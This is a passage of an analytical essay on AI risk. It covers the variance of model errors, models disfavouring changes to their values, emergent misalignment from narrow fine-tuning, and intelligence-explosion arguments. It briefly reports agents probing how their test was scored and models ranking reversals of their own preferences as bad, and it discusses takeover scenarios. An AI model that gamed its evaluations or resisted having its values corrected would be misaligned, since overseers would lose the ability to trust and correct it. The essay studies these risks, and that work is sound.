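Suppose one saw always cuts planks 3 mm too long, and another cuts half of them 3 mm too long and half 3 mm too short. Both have an average squared error of 9 mm². The first saw's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0, and the second saw's error is all variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model improves. If squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 2, total error falls from 12 to 3, but error-incoherence rises from 25 to 67 per cent.

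Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

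Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes further than their evidence, because answers can vary while the goal stays the same. A student who badly wants to pass an exam may guess at the hardest questions and give different answers each time.

The tasks also had definite right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for those tasks matched what people wanted. They acknowledge that bias could dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing. The OpenAI agents that tried in July 2026 to find out how their test was scored do not seem to have been making random mistakes. The study is good evidence that more capable models don't automatically become consistent, but it can't show whether inconsistent models have unstable goals or pursue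 stable goals unreliably.

### Do abler models object to having their values changed?

According to the goal-preservation argument, an agent will not want its final goals to change. Mazeika and colleagues tested for something similar by asking models to rank futures in which their own preferences had reversed. For example, a model that strongly prefers curing a disease to receiving money would have to rate a future in which it preferred the money. The larger the model, the more it tended to rank reversals of its strongest preferences as bad.

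This fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that models would act to protect their values. Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't indicate active resistance in current models. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is another reason for caution, because rankings like these had no reliable effect on how well models worked.

Ranking a reversal as bad is also different from reflecting on a goal. No one gave the models an argument against their preferences to evaluate. To test reflection, researchers could give a model a goal and an argument against it, ask whether it would revise the goal, and then set a task in which the old and new goals required different actions. A control group would get an irrelevant text of the same length instead of the argument. If models stated a new goal but kept acting on the old one, the statement would be poor evidence of a change. Even if their behaviour changed,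 researchers would need to rule out that the models were only following what they took to be an instruction.

### Can narrow training change a model's values?

Developers can change a model's values whether or not the model says it favours the change. One example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after training GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the rate of harmful responses to unrelated prompts at about 20 per cent for GPT-4o and 50 per cent for the more capable GPT-4.1.

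Other researchers got the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), it can also arise when models learn to cheat for reward, and even when they are rewarded for harmless material. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The model's score on an honesty test fell by much less, from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

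The damage therefore varies from one area to another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it also varies between questions. They could partly predict the pattern from the model's internal activity before the narrow training.

Part of the explanation seems to be that training changes something the model uses in many situations. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers found a single direction in the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, that was associated with misalignment. Adding this direction to the normal model made up to half of its answers misaligned, and removing it from the misaligned model eliminated the problem. Later work by the same group suggests that models learn to behave badly in general more easily than in only one area.

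These experiments are stronger evidence for independence than comparisons between released models, because they change the values of a single model without changing its size. They are also some evidence against Railton's hypothesis that moral responsiveness would be hard to remove from an intelligent system without damaging its other abilities. The misaligned Qwen model still gave coherent answers more than 99 per cent of the time, though this is only modest evidence that its abilities survived. A better check would be to run the same broad set of ability tests on a model before and after the narrow training.

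Training a model to behave badly in one way makes it behave badly in others, so its values seem to be linked. GPT-4.1's greater capability evidently did not protect it from this effect, though it differs from GPT-4o in other ways. If good behaviour spreads in the same way, developers may not have to teach a model every value separately. That would make good goals easier to instil, but it would not show that intelligence produces them.

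It can be hard to tell whether developers have removed a bad tendency. *Knowingly Wrong* cites experiments in which researchers mixed harmless examples into the narrow training, or gave the model harmless training afterwards. The model did well on general tests of its values but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the narrow training.

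## Does an intelligence explosion need a measurable quantity called intelligence?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is the best-known reason to expect that machines far more intelligent than people will soon follow human-level AI. The argument seems to treat intelligence as a quantity that machines can keep increasing, but nobody has yet measured such a quantity in both people and machines.

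### The proportionality thesis

The philosopher Chalmers (2010) sets out Good's reasoning step by step in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. If people build the first AI+, it will be more intelligent than they are, so it should also be better at designing intelligent systems. It can then design a system that surpasses it by as much as it surpasses its designers, and after enough repetitions the result is AI++. Chalmers accepts that a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop could prevent the designers from using their abilities, and claims only that AI++ will follow if nothing does.

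The crucial assumption is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

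Chalmers recognises that it might fail. Perhaps a 10 per cent increase in intelligence allows only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. To see how much this matters, suppose for simplicity that the first improvement adds 10 points to a machine's intelligence.

| Size of each gain compared with the last | First gains | Total after 10 generations | Total after 50 generations |
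|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10, 5, 2.5 | Just under 20 | Just under 20 |
| The same | 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 500 |
| 1.1 times | 10, 11, 12.1 | 159 | 11,639 |

If each gain is half the last, the total never exceeds twice the first gain, but if each is 1.1 times the last, the total grows without limit. So whether there is an explosion depends on a modest difference in the strength of the feedback.

The pace also depends on how long each generation takes. If the first takes two years and each new machine thinks twice as fast as its designer, the next ones take one year, six months, three months and so on, so infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop this speedup after a finite number of generations.

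### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The table treats every point of intelligence as the same amount, but many scales don't work this way.

- An ordinal scale gives only an order. The winner of a race finished ahead of the runner-up, but their positions don't show by how much.
- On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. Warming a room from 10 to 20 °C is the same change as warming it from 20 to 30 °C. Yet 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C, and in Fahrenheit the two temperatures are 68 and 50.
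- A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one plank is twice as long as another.

Suppose four successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a test. The gains double each time, which looks like the start of an explosion. But the base-2 logarithms of the same scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which rise steadily. Both scales put the machines in the same order, so if the test measures only order, neither scale is more correct and the scores alone can't establish an explosion.

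This is true even of growth that reaches infinity by a fixed date. If a machine's intelligence after $t$ months is $1/(18-t)$, it becomes infinite at 18 months, but its reciprocal, $18-t$, falls by one each month.

IQ doesn't solve the problem, because its scale comes from the spread of scores among people. Chen points out that raising an AI system's IQ from 50 to 55 might be a major technical advance even though the difference looks small on a human scale. Average human scores have also risen by an estimated 5 to 25 points per generation, and many researchers doubt that intelligence has risen as much.

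The Epoch Capabilities Index is closer to an interval scale. If its statistical model is right, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. It then makes sense to say that progress has doubled in speed, from 15 points a year to 30, but not that a model scoring 160 is twice as capable as one scoring 80. Anthropic's test for a sustained doubling in the speed of AI progress compares rates in this way.

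Chalmers concedes that his argument would fail on some scales, perhaps including a logarithmic one. He answers that we should only use scales that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence. This is of limited help, because few people have a clear intuition about whether the step from a mouse to a person is larger than the step from a person to some imagined machine.

### Replacing intelligence with another ability

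Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs two capacities, which he calls G and H. G is self-amplifying, which means that a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. H is an ability we care about, and large enough increases in G always bring increases in H. For example, G might be programming ability and H might be skill at a certain kind of reasoning.

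Suppose people can create a system with $\delta$ times as much G as they have, where $\delta$ is greater than 1. That system can then create one with at least $\delta$ times as much G as its own. After $n$ generations,

$$G_n\ge\delta^{\,n}G_0$$

If $\delta$ is 1.1, G rises a thousandfold in 73 generations, and H rises with it.

This version shows why correlations between abilities matter so much. Chalmers thinks an explosion is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and suggests that some measures of intelligence may be more closely related to calculation than to wisdom. If programming ability exploded and wisdom did not, machines would become extraordinarily good at carrying out projects without getting any better at choosing which ones to pursue.

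He thinks motivation is the most likely obstacle. People may refuse to build such machines, or a machine may realise that creating a more intelligent successor isn't in its interests. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would have a good reason not to build a successor if it couldn't be sure the successor would care about paperclips.

The new version still depends on a ratio scale, because "1.1 times as much programming ability" makes sense only on one, and a programming test doesn't provide it. It would be better to start with something that has natural units, such as time, money or computation.

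### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may approach the human level. But he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than ours. Very rapid growth seldom lasts. A 1960 model, for example, predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad therefore considers an intelligence explosion improbable from the start and asks for correspondingly strong evidence.

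He expects good ideas to become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving at a steady exponential rate between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, and manufacturers made up for it with vastly more researchers and money.

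Defenders can reply that AI would supply the extra research effort itself. Thorstad answers that ideas run out because of the nature of the problem, no matter who works on it. He is right, but the pace of progress depends on whether difficulty or effort grows faster. If a new generation of AI supplies four times the research effort, progress speeds up if the problems are three times as hard and slows down if they are five times as hard.

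Bottlenecks and physical limits are further obstacles. If engineers can eliminate nine tenths of a program's running time but can't shorten the rest, the program will run at most ten times as fast. The best chips already have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. But Chalmers sees little reason to think human brains are near the limits of what physics allows, so machines might far surpass people before growth stops.

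Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent as they were at the start.

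But whether growth is linear depends on the scale. Chess strength is usually measured in Elo ratings, where every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly while its odds grow exponentially. Thorstad's evidence is a good reason not to infer an intelligence explosion from better hardware, but it can't establish that intelligence itself grows slowly.

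Thorstad is more persuasive when he argues that there is little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their abilities was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

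Bostrom's argument uses a formula in which intelligence, $I$, grows faster when designers apply more effort and slower when each improvement takes more effort, which he calls recalcitrance:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{\text{design effort}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets growth that reaches infinity in a finite time by assuming that improvements become easier as machines become more intelligent. He appeals to the history of computing, supposing that capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But Thorstad points out that the effort behind better chips rose enormously, which suggests that improvements became harder.

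Yudkowsky made a different case in 2013, which concerned the return on cognitive investment, meaning how much thinking ability one gains from a given amount of work on improving the thinker. He argued that human evolution is evidence against steeply diminishing returns, because the later steps towards the modern human brain did not take vastly longer than the earlier ones. This evidence is broader than the example of Turing, but it stops at the human level. Evolution also lacked the feedback that an intelligence explosion requires, because natural selection didn't get better at producing brains as brains improved.

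### Measuring research instead of intelligence

Since then, economists have begun to study the feedback directly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration". In a research note for METR (2026), two of them explain that they stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some writers use it for any contribution by AI to AI research and others only for full automation.

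They start from algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computation to train a model to a given level of performance. Efficiency has a ratio scale, because it doubles when the same result takes half the computation. By one simple measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

The main feedback loop has three links. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three is greater than 1:

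$$\text{return to research}\times\frac{\%\ \text{change in effort}}{\%\ \text{change in capability}}\times\frac{\%\ \text{change in capability}}{\%\ \text{change in efficiency}}>1$$

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. They define capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes the last elasticity about 6.5. The middle one must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by at least about 15 per cent.

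Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the earlier model was released, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, since $4^{1/16}\approx1.09$. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration. Progress would then continue, but its percentage growth rate would fall unless people kept adding researchers or computing power.

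They emphasise that this calculation is rough. The engineers probably overestimated their gains, so the true figure may be lower than 9 per cent, but an average since early 2025 could also hide a recent rise. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but they also cite one of tenfold growth. If the tenfold estimate is right and the other figures stay the same, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again. In the METR note, the two researchers say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

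The choice of scale for capability doesn't affect the test's result. If Cunningham and colleagues had squared all their capability values, the last elasticity would have doubled to 13 and the middle one would have halved, leaving the product unchanged. Capability is only an intermediate step between better algorithms and more research, so its units cancel. Researchers can therefore establish a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency without agreeing on a measure of intelligence. They still have to choose a scale for capability to claim that capability itself is accelerating.

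The acceleration might also be limited to the abilities that AI research needs. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI could improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but slowly at messier work. Chalmers's G would then explode without a similar increase in many of the abilities he calls H.

Leading AI researchers now take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) has 22 authors, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The possible trigger in the title is the automation of AI research, which doesn't require a machine to reach any particular level of intelligence.

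### Danger without general intelligence

Rapid progress could be dangerous because it leaves people little time to respond. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might make it harder for people to keep control. Bostrom argues that a sudden explosion also makes it likely that one system or project will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 argument for existential risk doesn't need an intelligence explosion. According to Thorstad, it relies on more ordinary sources of power, such as hacking, money, coordination, social influence and access to weapons. Dung cites Carlsmith to support his own view that superiority in some strategically important domains might be enough.

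Thorstad replies that arguments like this need more support. If AI improves gradually, governments and rival systems have more time to react. The catastrophe would also have to be enormous, since even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably not destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Examples of AI hacking a bank or manipulating voters don't show that AI could do either.

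Weakness in a single domain might also protect people. Suppose a takeover requires five different steps, and a system has a 0.9 probability of succeeding at each, independently of the others. Its overall chance is $0.9^5$, or about 59 per cent. If its probability at one step is only 0.1, its overall chance falls to about 7 per cent. But a system with money or persuasive skill could get people to do that step for it, so the protection depends on which abilities the system lacks and whether it could get people to supply them.

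In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether highly advanced AI has to be a unified agent. He described a world of many separate AI services, each doing a limited job, such as translating documents, designing circuits or developing other services. Together they could do almost anything people wanted, including automating AI research, without any one of them pursuing long-term goals of its own.

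The feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe is compatible with Drexler's picture, because no step in it requires an agent with goals. Research could accelerate enormously without producing the uncontrollable goal-seeker in the argument for existential risk. The danger would then be closer to the one Müller and Cannon accept, that people might misuse powerful tools or design them badly. Whether Drexler's picture is accurate depends partly on what companies choose to build, and OpenAI's tests in July 2026 involved agents, not just services that do narrow tasks.

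The word "superintelligence" can make all these abilities sound like one quantity. Thorstad cites Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whose minimum target is a machine 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a person. That target requires a ratio scale of intelligence, which nobody has. Chalmers's comparison with the mouse requires at least an interval scale. Bostrom's definition is less demanding, because one can check whether a machine greatly exceeds people in each domain separately, without adding up the results.

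A machine that surpassed people only at planning, persuasion and hacking would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. Whether it was more intelligent than a person overall would depend on how we weighted each ability. But engineers could test its ability to break into a power station's computers.
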